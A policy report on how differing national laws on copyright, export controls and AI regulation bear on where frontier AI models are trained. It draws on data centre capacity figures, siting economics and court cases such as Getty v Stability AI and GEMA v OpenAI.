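# Where frontier AI models are trained when national laws differ, and what that does to oversight

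## Which laws can apply to a training run, and what would show that a law moved it?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips are housed in data centres in particular countries, and countries differ on what an AI developer may do. The EU permits developers to copy copyrighted works for training unless the owner has opted out, while US courts apply a general test of "fair use". Privacy laws differ on when a developer may use personal data and which foreign companies have to comply. Under its export controls, the United States requires a licence to supply its most advanced chips to some companies but not to others.

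These differences may give a developer a reason to train in one country rather than another. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, calls it a loophole that a company can copy works where copyright law allows it, then sell the finished model in countries that would have forbidden the copying. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments compete through their AI, privacy and intellectual property rules, and that this competition forces a trade-off between firms shopping for lenient rules and a world market split by incompatible ones.

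It is harder to tell whether developers move their training for such reasons. To tell, one must know which law applies to which part of a run, and be able to distinguish a move caused by law from one caused by cheap electricity.

### The steps of a run

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into six stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. A slightly different division suits legal questions, because laws apply to acts such as copying, storing and selling.

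A developer first collects data, mostly with programs that download web pages in bulk. It then stores the data and cleans it by removing duplicates and harmful material. In the next step, called pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which some developers own and others rent. Later rounds of training refine the model with less computation and a good deal of human labour. The developer then stores the weights, which make up the finished model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them across a border like any other file. Finally, the developer offers the model to users.

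Two units describe the size of all this. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number used in training measures the size of a run. An H100-equivalent is a measure of capacity: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, working at 40 per cent of its peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), therefore gets through

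100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Capacity and FLOP work differently in law because capacity is located in a building that an inspector could visit, while FLOP count computation that a developer can spread over several buildings.

An invented company shows how far the steps can scatter. Larkfield has its headquarters in London and trains a model as follows.

| Step | What Larkfield does | Where |
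|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Downloads web pages and books to rented servers | United States |
| Storing and cleaning data | Keeps the dataset and pays contractors to filter it | Japan |
| Running the chips | Rents 100,000 H100-equivalents from a local operator | Malaysia |
| Later rounds of training | Refines the model with staff and paid raters | Canada |
| Storing the weights | Keeps the master copy | Ireland |
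| Offering the model | Sells access to businesses | Germany |

Rättzén writes that a developer can easily relocate both servers and staff almost anywhere. That describes the storage of data and weights well, but it is much less accurate for the Malaysian step, because a cluster of that size needs a purpose-built site and well over 100 megawatts of electricity. The steps differ in how easily a developer can move them and in which law the developer would avoid by doing so.

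### Five jurisdiction hooks

A jurisdiction hook is the fact that gives a state's law its hold on an activity. Five of them matter for training runs.

Copyright law can apply at every step of training, but each country's law mostly covers only acts on its own territory. *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) explains that, under EU rules, a court applies the law of the country whose protection the copyright holder claims, and that law protects the holder only against acts in that country. So if Larkfield downloaded a British photographer's pictures in the United States and stored them in Japan, the photographer could not rely on British law against the copying. The photographer would have to rely on US law for the download, Japanese law for the storage, and Malaysian law for any copies made during the run.

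The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, in London over the training of its image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI pleaded that it had trained the model, and downloaded and stored all the images, outside the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that by the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim.

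Copying usually takes place where the hardware is, since a copy is made on the server that stores it. The two locations can differ when staff in London give instructions to machines in Malaysia. Rättzén expects some courts to be more sympathetic than others to the argument that such copying happens where the staff are, and thinks the argument hopeless once the staff have moved too. The hardware's location can also bring a training run under laws unrelated to copying. The host state (the country where the data centre is) can license the building, control its power supply or question its operator. Its laws can apply to stored data, the running of the chips, later rounds of training and stored weights. It has little power over a sale in Germany, unless the model also answers German users from machines in the host state.

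A state that applies its law based on where a company is headquartered can in principle regulate all six steps, because it is regulating the company that orders them. Britain could forbid Larkfield from doing in Malaysia what it may not do in Britain. Poesen considers a similar rule for copyright, under which the law of the developer's country of residence would govern training everywhere, but objects that a developer could then change its residence. A state can close part of that gap by considering where the parent company is headquartered as well as the subsidiary. The United States did so in November 2026 with a chip rule that covers customers if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

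The EU's AI Act applies according to the market served. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models begin with "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU, wherever it was trained. Larkfield comes under the Act because it has German customers. Strictly, the Act covers only this last step, but it affects the earlier ones by attaching conditions to the sale. One condition is a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and lawyers disagree about how far this condition reaches back into training. Rättzén reads it, together with an explanatory recital in the Act, as obliging providers to respect EU opt-outs even when they trained abroad. Poesen replies that the condition requires only a policy and does not change the territorial reach of copyright law. Poesen's reading seems closer to the text, since recitals do not bind, as Rättzén also points out.

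Getty tried to use the British market in a similar way, arguing that bringing the trained model into the UK was itself an infringement. DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026) explains that the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the pictures. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Whatever that court decides, a law that applies through the market cannot reach a foreign provider that neither sells nor operates in the territory, a limit that *Beyond Training* (2026) concedes for domestic AI regulation in general.

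Finally, a law can apply because of where the technology came from. US export controls cover American chips even after they leave the country, as well as many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for qualifying users with US headquarters. Larkfield's Malaysian operator could therefore expand its cluster only with American permission, although neither company is American. This is a compute hook, meaning one that depends on chips or on an amount of computing power, so it applies to the steps that need many chips. It does not apply to data collection, and it mostly does not apply to the finished weights, because the same rule abolished the separate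 export-control category for them.

Governments can combine grounds for applying a law. The rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) uses both the origin of the chips and the location of the customer's headquarters to cover remote access, which means using chips in a distant data centre over a network. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

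### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

Bengio and colleagues describe regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Because a training run can move without the firm, this report defines the term slightly more broadly, as lawfully arranging where an activity takes place so that a more permissive law applies to it. UNU's *AI governance arbitrage* compares the practice to merchants docking a few miles along the coast, in another jurisdiction, to avoid a king's tax.

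*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) offers a more exact test for a close relative of arbitrage, conduct on the line between avoiding a law and evading it. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and bring the firm some benefit over ordinary compliance. Arbitrage must be lawful, which separates it from diversion, the unlawful passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that may not have them. Larkfield would be engaging in arbitrage if it rented chips in Malaysia because Malaysian copyright law suited it better, but in diversion if it got chips by lying to a supplier about who would use them, even if it trained the same model.

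Two other things can look like departures in the news, though neither moves any training. A firm may withhold a product from a country such as Germany while training the model where it always would have. Or a firm may only warn that it could leave. OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints", as Rättzén quotes it. This is a forecast about innovation in general and does not commit OpenAI to moving.

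### What would show that a law was the cause

A law has moved a training run only if the firm would have trained somewhere else under equal laws. Suppose Larkfield could train in Britain or Malaysia. Malaysia is $40 million cheaper for power, chips and finance, and its copyright law saves another $10 million in licences and expected lawsuits. Larkfield would choose Malaysia even without the copyright saving, so the law did not move the run. If Malaysia were instead $5 million more expensive before legal costs, the same $10 million saving would make it cheaper overall, and the law would have moved the run.

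It is hard to show that a law moved a training run because outsiders can see where a developer trains a model, but almost never the calculations behind that choice. They do know roughly how large the other costs are. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a 10% difference in the cost of power or chips comes to tens of millions. Any legal savings have to be weighed against differences of that size. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into line with the AI Act. The figure is not for frontier models, but a cost of that order would be far too small to decide where to train one, whereas the risk of losing a large copyright case might be big enough to matter.

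Before concluding that a law moved a training run, one has to check more ordinary explanations. The site may have had electricity available sooner or more cheaply, an investor or government may have offered money on condition that the data centre be built there, or the firm may have been able to get chips there that it could not get elsewhere. Chip supply is a rival explanation when the claim is about copyright law. But export controls work by making chips scarce in one place, so a claim about them requires distinguishing that scarcity from an ordinary shortage.

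The best evidence is a comparison before and after a legal change, with a group of firms that the change did not affect. The November 2026 chip rule may allow such a comparison. Data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover their other customers, who use the same buildings and electricity. If the Chinese companies move their training runs elsewhere and the other customers stay, few explanations other than the law would remain. The comparison would be less clear in Malaysia, where the rule also changed the supply of new chips.

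The firm's own disclosures, such as filings, court pleadings and contracts, come next. They are good evidence of where a model was trained but often poor evidence of why it was trained there. Stability AI stated in its pleadings that the training had not happened in Britain, and the location mattered a great deal in court. This does not show that the company trained abroad because of British copyright law, since a young company may use a large cluster overseas for reasons of price and supply. An admission of motive would be stronger evidence, especially if it embarrassed the firm.

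Press reports based on identifiable sources or documents are weaker evidence than disclosures. They can reveal what a firm would rather keep quiet, but the reader usually cannot check what the source knew or wanted. Lobbying statements are the weakest evidence. On its own, such a statement proves only that a firm threatened to leave, and the firm gains from being believed whether or not it would ever move.

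A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Rättzén, writing in 2024, had seen no developer move its training to escape copyright law. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act in 2025, when firms were still working out how to respond to it. Both observations deserve some weight, but Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed, and a company that had planned its training around a lenient copyright law would have good reason not to mention it.

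## Where are frontier models trained today, and what decides the place?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and most frontier training runs very probably take place there too. The second claim is partly an inference. Satellite images and building permits show where the large clusters are, but developers do not always say which cluster trained which model.

### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

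The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips through customs records, company filings and satellite images. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Using the same data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, because Chinese buyers rely more on less powerful chips. An older Epoch AI count covers large clusters instead of chip deliveries. In that count, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France far behind.

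Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Unlike the 72% above, this figure counts computing power by owner rather than location, so it includes the five companies' data centres abroad and excludes chips that other companies own in the United States. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives as roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents. That excludes smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

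The companies that train the best-known models are often not the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five frontier developers had at their disposal in December 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
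| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI, probably the largest compute user of the five labs, owns very little of its hardware. Google DeepMind uses well under half of the chips Google owns, because Google also rents them to customers and runs its own services on them. The median estimates of the five labs' use add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, and concludes that the five probably used less than half.

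The estimate for OpenAI is firmer than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a cross-check based on the company's reported cloud spending, which gives an only slightly lower estimate of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That memo is weaker evidence because it contains a rival's guess, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

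A data centre's owner and user can even be competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Jurisdiction is still simple to determine here because the owner, the user and the building are all American. It is harder to determine for a company like Larkfield, whose headquarters, landlord and data are in different countries.

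### The largest sites

The late-November 2026 data from Epoch AI cover 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest by computing power are all American:

| Site | State | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
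| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The next generation will follow the same pattern. The five sites with the largest planned capacity are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is planned to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI sets a lower size threshold for foreign sites than for American ones, so the threshold does not explain the imbalance, though its coverage is incomplete everywhere. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that China had three of the sixty-odd largest sites in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity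 of Colossus 2.

Colossus 2 could finish Larkfield's 90-day training run in about six days, so many smaller sites could host a run of that size. But a developer that wants to use several times more computation and finish within a few months has only a handful of campuses to choose from.

One site can serve users, run experiments and train several models at once, so its capacity doesn't show how much training happens there. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development. Epoch AI had earlier found that, within research and development in 2024, experiments used more computing power than final training runs did.

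Poleg charts training computation by country using Epoch AI's database of notable models, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart goes by the countries associated with each model, so a Chinese model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would normally count as Chinese. The chart is therefore a good guide to who trains frontier models, but not to where the training takes place.

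### Speed matters more than price

The most detailed public attempt to explain where companies build comes from three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, model the value of a new 100-megawatt AI data centre over its lifetime in ten countries. They include construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes, expected revenue and the time it takes to start operating. In the United States such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and these changes would reduce that value by the following amounts:

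| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Doubling the price of electricity | 441 |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

A late opening costs so much because the chips at the modelled site bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity costs less than 5% of annual revenue in the baseline. Most of the spending is on chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

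Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for a site and much of the planning, and times vary widely within each country. OpenAI had power for the first phase at Abilene in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a smaller data centre there.

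The authors call their conclusions tentative because the companies keep much of the relevant data private. The model also describes a site too small for frontier training today. That probably makes it understate the value of speed, because a developer that trains a better AI model sooner also gains customers, and the model leaves out that benefit.

Connecting to the electricity grid is the usual cause of delay. In the United States, a new source of power took five years on average to connect in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Some developers avoid the wait for a connection by installing gas turbines on site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a partial solution.

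Some countries also don't have enough electricity. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 2.5% of China's, but 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI (2025). A campus the size of the one planned in Wisconsin would take around 7% of Britain's average load, not counting cooling.

Laws cause much of this delay. Planning rules, environmental permits and the rules that order the grid queue all affect where companies build. The claim that "regulation" drives AI development abroad may therefore be true of grid connection rules without being true of copyright law.

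### Capital, chips, security, staff and neighbours

A frontier campus costs around $29 billion per gigawatt on Epoch AI's figures, which would put the Wisconsin site above $65 billion. Only a few companies can spend that much, and most of them are American, but they can also build abroad. A shortage of money does not seem to be limiting them for now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a study of Anthropic's expansion, which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Government subsidies have to be very large to affect where companies build, because 70 to 80% of the construction budget goes on equipment that is priced on a world market.

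Countries differ in their access to chips, even where prices are similar. Export controls and weaker domestic production limit the chips China can install at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Security is harder to measure in money. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product, and during training the weights are stored in a building that local staff maintain and the host state can enter. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer a country whose government and cloud companies they trust. The Carnegie model leaves this out, so it may overstate how attractive some foreign sites are to a frontier developer.

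Wages have little effect on where models are trained. India has much lower construction and labour costs than the United States but comes below it in the Carnegie ranking because projects there take longer. A shortage of particular skills, such as power engineering, can delay a site. The researchers who design a training run can work from another continent, as Larkfield's do.

Local opposition to data centres also affects projects mainly by delaying them. Some of that opposition comes from concern about household electricity bills. *Five concerns about AI data centers and what to do about them*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, explains that in some regions utilities pay generators a fee based on forecast demand, so bills can rise before a data centre is built. In other regions generators are paid only for the electricity they deliver, so the forecast doesn't raise bills.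 If opposition, permits and grid queues together added a year to American projects, the United States would fall from second place to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The American lead is large, but it depends on a head start in building that other countries could match.

### Why training can happen far from users

These forces have little to do with where a model's users live. The chips in a training run need extremely fast links to one another because they constantly exchange partial results. They need little communication with the outside world beyond receiving the data at the start and sending out the weights at the end.

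This traffic matters little, because sending the data and the model takes far less time than a training run of several weeks, whether the site is in Ohio or Johor. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a 60-terabyte text dataset takes about 13 hours to send, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes less than half an hour.

Serving users differs from training because someone is waiting for each answer. Light in a glass fibre needs at least a tenth of a second to travel from London to Malaysia and back, and real cables take longer routes. A person reading a long chatbot reply will not notice the delay, but it is more of a nuisance in a spoken conversation or when software calls the model hundreds of times in sequence. Some customers want their data to stay in their own country, and some laws require it, which gives cloud companies another reason to run models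 near their customers.

A good deal of serving also crosses borders, so its contrast with training should not be exaggerated. The World Bank describes computing power as highly tradable and estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports. Geography also limits training, because the need for fast links keeps most of a run's chips close together, although developers are learning to spread them farther apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, and points to Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus. If the distances grow, a single run could one day span two countries and have two host states.

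### Builds outside the United States and China

The Gulf has the strongest economic case for hosting data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before accounting for the risk of war, a data centre in the UAE would be worth about 3.5% more than the same one in the United States, mostly because it would open sooner. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

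The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has weakened the case for building in the Gulf. An Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In the model, the UAE drops to 1.7% below the United States if the war delays projects by six months and raises some costs, and to 7.8% below if the conflict lasts longer. No frontier training run in the Gulf is publicly known. Stargate UAE should be able to host one if OpenAI completes it, but a campus of that size could equally well be used to serve users in the region.

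In the EU, the main public project is the European Commission's plan for AI "gigafactories", large shared clusters meant for training and other work. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. It then postponed the formal call for proposals, and a year later Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun, so the gigafactories neither train nor run frontier models at present. Abilene, meanwhile, went from its first chip delivery to about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in six months. The major private sites that companies have disclosed in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle alone. France has a gigawatt-scale project on the way, but it will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

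Several of these forces favour the Nordic countries. Finland and Canada come just behind the United States in the Carnegie ranking. Finland has a cool climate and quick enough construction, and it is in the EU, so a developer there would have both good economics and European copyright law. So far, however, none of the five largest frontier sites running or planned is Nordic, and there is no public record of a frontier training run in the region. Data centres in Finland or Norway may well run frontier models for European customers, but that would not mean developers train them there.

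Malaysia is the other country to watch. Epoch AI's list of large sites includes two in the southern state of Johor, both belonging to the operator DayOne. Both are much smaller than the largest American sites.

### How large a legal difference would have to be

A three-month delay costs the modelled 100-megawatt site $178 million, or about $2 million a day. At that rate, the hypothetical $10 million copyright saving in the earlier Larkfield example is worth about as much as opening five days sooner. No sensible company would choose a country for that saving if the grid connection there took a month longer. A legal advantage would have to be worth roughly $900 million over the life of a single mid-sized site to make up for Germany's timetable, which is 18 months slower than the American one.

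As sites grow, a law has to cost a developer more to outweigh the loss from opening late. If that loss increases in proportion to size, a gigawatt campus would lose more than $5 billion by opening a year late. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The cost of complying with a law, such as writing a copyright policy or keeping records, does not usually grow with the number of chips. But the cost of a ban on using certain data, or of damages for each copied work, could grow as fast as the loss from delay.

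A smaller legal difference might be enough to decide the location in two situations. The first is when sites are closely matched. A few months' delay could change the order of the United States, the UAE, Finland and Canada in the Carnegie ranking, and a legal saving of a few hundred million dollars would have a similar effect. The second is when a developer rents chips already in operation, since it doesn't have to wait years for power and the remaining differences in cost may be small. But few clusters outside the United States and China are now large enough for a frontier run, so a developer looking for a more lenient country may find no suitable chips to rent.

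A developer that moved only its final training run abroad to avoid a copyright claim would still be exposed to one if it experimented at home, because experiments copy training data too. It would have to find foreign computing capacity for much of its research as well.

These factors hardly affect where developers collect and store data, which costs little compared with the training run. A modest legal difference could move those steps elsewhere while the training stays in Texas or Tennessee.

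## Do developers train where copyright law is most permissive?

No public record shows a developer moving a frontier training run to another country because of copyright law. The law still gives developers a reason to move, because some countries allow copying for AI training that others forbid, and a court judges each act of copying by the law of the place where it happened.

### What six legal systems allow

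Several countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Some versions let the owner opt out.

Japan's copyright exception is among the broadest. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, and the article gives data analysis as an example. It covers companies as well as universities, and owners have no general right to opt out. But the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 that copying a database that is sold for data analysis could cause such harm. In the agency's view, the article also doesn't protect a developer that trains a model to reproduce a work's creative expression, because the developer wants people to enjoy the result.

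Singapore's computational data analysis exception, in force since 2021, has no opt-out either, and a website's terms of use cannot override it. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it may not bypass a paywall. It may share its copies only for verifying results or for joint research. That limit could be a problem for a developer that cleans data in Singapore and hands it to a separate company for training elsewhere. *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an article by Douzenis for the consultancy Oxford Economics, rates Singapore's rules the clearest and most flexible among seven Asia-Pacific economies.

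The EU's exception for commercial text and data mining, Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, covers works that the developer can lawfully access. Copyright owners can opt out, but for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

Britain has had a text and data mining exception since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed an exception for commercial use that would let rights holders opt out. Musicians, writers and publishers opposed the plan, and by March 2026 the government no longer preferred it. Australia has no mining exception, and its government ruled one out in October 2025. Douzenis notes that licensing arrangements there are still under discussion.

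The United States has no specific rule for AI training. Its courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, and warned that better evidence would often defeat a fair use defence. A few months earlier, a judge in Delaware had rejected fair use in a case about a legal search tool built on a competitor's material. None of these trial-court decisions binds other judges.

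Suppose Larkfield, the invented London company, wants to train a commercial model on a public web page whose owner has opted out in machine-readable form and on a novel from a pirate site.

| Place of copying | Web page with an opt-out | Novel from a pirate site |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Generally lawful | No express ban in the exception, but officials advise against it |
| Singapore | Lawful | Unlawful if Larkfield knows the copy is pirated |
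| EU | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| UK | Needs a licence, on the usual reading | Unlawful |
| Australia | Needs a licence, on the usual reading | Unlawful |
| United States | May be fair use | Trial judges have differed |

Larkfield would gain most from moving if it wanted to train on material whose owners had opted out or expected payment. It would gain much less if it wanted to use pirated copies, because only Japan's exception sets no explicit condition on where copies come from, and using them would be a risk even there.

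### The loophole and its conditions

These differences create the loophole Rättzén describes, in which a developer copies works in a lenient country and sells the model in a strict one. Copyright owners in the strict country keep their legal rights, but Rättzén argues that those rights would give no protection against AI training if enough developers trained elsewhere.

The loophole works only if all the copying happens abroad. If Larkfield assembled its dataset on a British server and sent it to Japan for training, it would already have copied the works in Britain. Some American courts go a little further and let a copyright owner claim foreign profits resulting from an infringing copy made in the United States. A developer that collected pirated books in California and trained in Osaka might therefore owe the books' copyright owners profits from the Osaka run.

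A developer that trains its model abroad may still be sued at home. A court has to decide whether it may hear a case and then which country's law to apply. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) analyses the separate EU regulations on these two questions. A copyright owner can usually sue a company in the EU country where the company has its seat, even over copying that took place elsewhere, but the choice of court does not change which country's law governs the copying. Britain's Supreme Court similarly let an English court hear a claim under American copyright law about *Star Wars* helmets in 2011. Larkfield might therefore have to defend its Japanese copying before a judge in London, and it would win if Article 30-4 covered that copying.

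Rättzén looks to patent law for a way to close the loophole. Manufacturers could once take a process patented in one country, use it in another where no patent applied, and ship the goods back. Patent treaties now let the patent owner block imports of products made directly by the process. A similar copyright treaty would let a country block a model if training it in that country would have infringed copyright.

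The comparison with patents is imperfect because a manufacturer usually uses a patented process to make the whole product, whereas each photograph or article contributes very little to a model. If any copyright owner could block the import, a single photographer could keep out a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A treaty would probably have to give owners some form of payment instead.

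Rättzén also worries that if many countries extended their copyright laws abroad, developers would face several laws for the same act of copying. A developer could usually obey all of them by following the strictest, but the strictest large market would then set the rules for training everywhere, including in countries whose parliaments had chosen a more lenient law. Rättzén therefore considers regulating what models produce instead of what goes into them. A court can apply German law to an answer shown to a user in Germany without having to establish where the model was trained.

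### Whether the finished model counts as a copy

British law already has a rule similar to the patent rule. Importing an article can infringe copyright if making it in Britain would have done so. Getty relied on this rule when it sued over Stable Diffusion (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). It asked the court to imagine that the training had taken place in Britain, and to treat the resulting weights as an infringing copy.

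Getty needed this argument because it had dropped its direct claim about training in Britain. The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that the parties had fought over the abandoned claims "all the way to closing submissions". The judge wanted this stated in the order so that nobody could later say the court had decided those claims. The case therefore leaves open whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright.

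The import claim failed because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty argues on appeal that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy. Tobitt (2025) reported that the High Court judge gave permission to appeal because the question could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and other software.

A victory for Getty would close much of the loophole for models like Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. According to the law firm HLC's summary, the claim concerned downloads in the UK from online locations abroad. But most frontier developers keep their weights on their own or rented servers and sell access over the internet. If those servers are outside the UK, a British customer receives the model's answers without importing the model. Larkfield's German customers use its model in the same way, and a rule about imported articles would not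 easily apply to such a service.

In November 2025, one week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies. It found that the EU mining exception did not apply, because the exception covers copying for analysis and keeping lyrics in the finished model goes beyond that. The court also held OpenAI responsible for lyrics in the chatbot's answers, rejecting the argument that users had produced them by typing the prompts. OpenAI could still appeal.

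If weights can contain a copy of lyrics, a developer that trained a model in Japan and put the weights on a server in Frankfurt would be copying the lyrics in Germany, even if the training had been lawful. The developer could avoid this by keeping the weights out of Germany, but it would still be responsible for lyrics that its service showed to German users.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, argues against treating memorisation this way. It describes memorisation as an unintended error, possibly comparable to the incidental inclusion of one work in the background of another. This is a good argument against outlawing a whole training run because the model memorised a few texts. It is less convincing for the lyrics themselves, since anyone who can get a song's full lyrics from a chatbot has less reason to visit a site that pays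 to license them.

The British and German decisions conflict less than they appear to. Getty's import claim did not depend on finding its pictures in the weights, while GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. Together, the decisions suggest that training abroad protects a developer fairly well against owners whose works leave no recognisable trace in the model, but poorly against owners whose works users can retrieve. Developers can reduce the second risk without relocating training, by removing duplicate texts beforehand and filtering the model's answers.

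### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. The claimant, Like Company, runs Hungarian news sites, one of which had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included details that were not in the article, such as the dimensions of a pool. Like Company sued Google under the EU's press publishers' right, which resembles copyright and covers the online use of news articles. It also alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles.

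A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training. Preiss (2026) reported in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* that the judges asked at the March 2026 hearing whether Google's training abroad escapes copyright rules.

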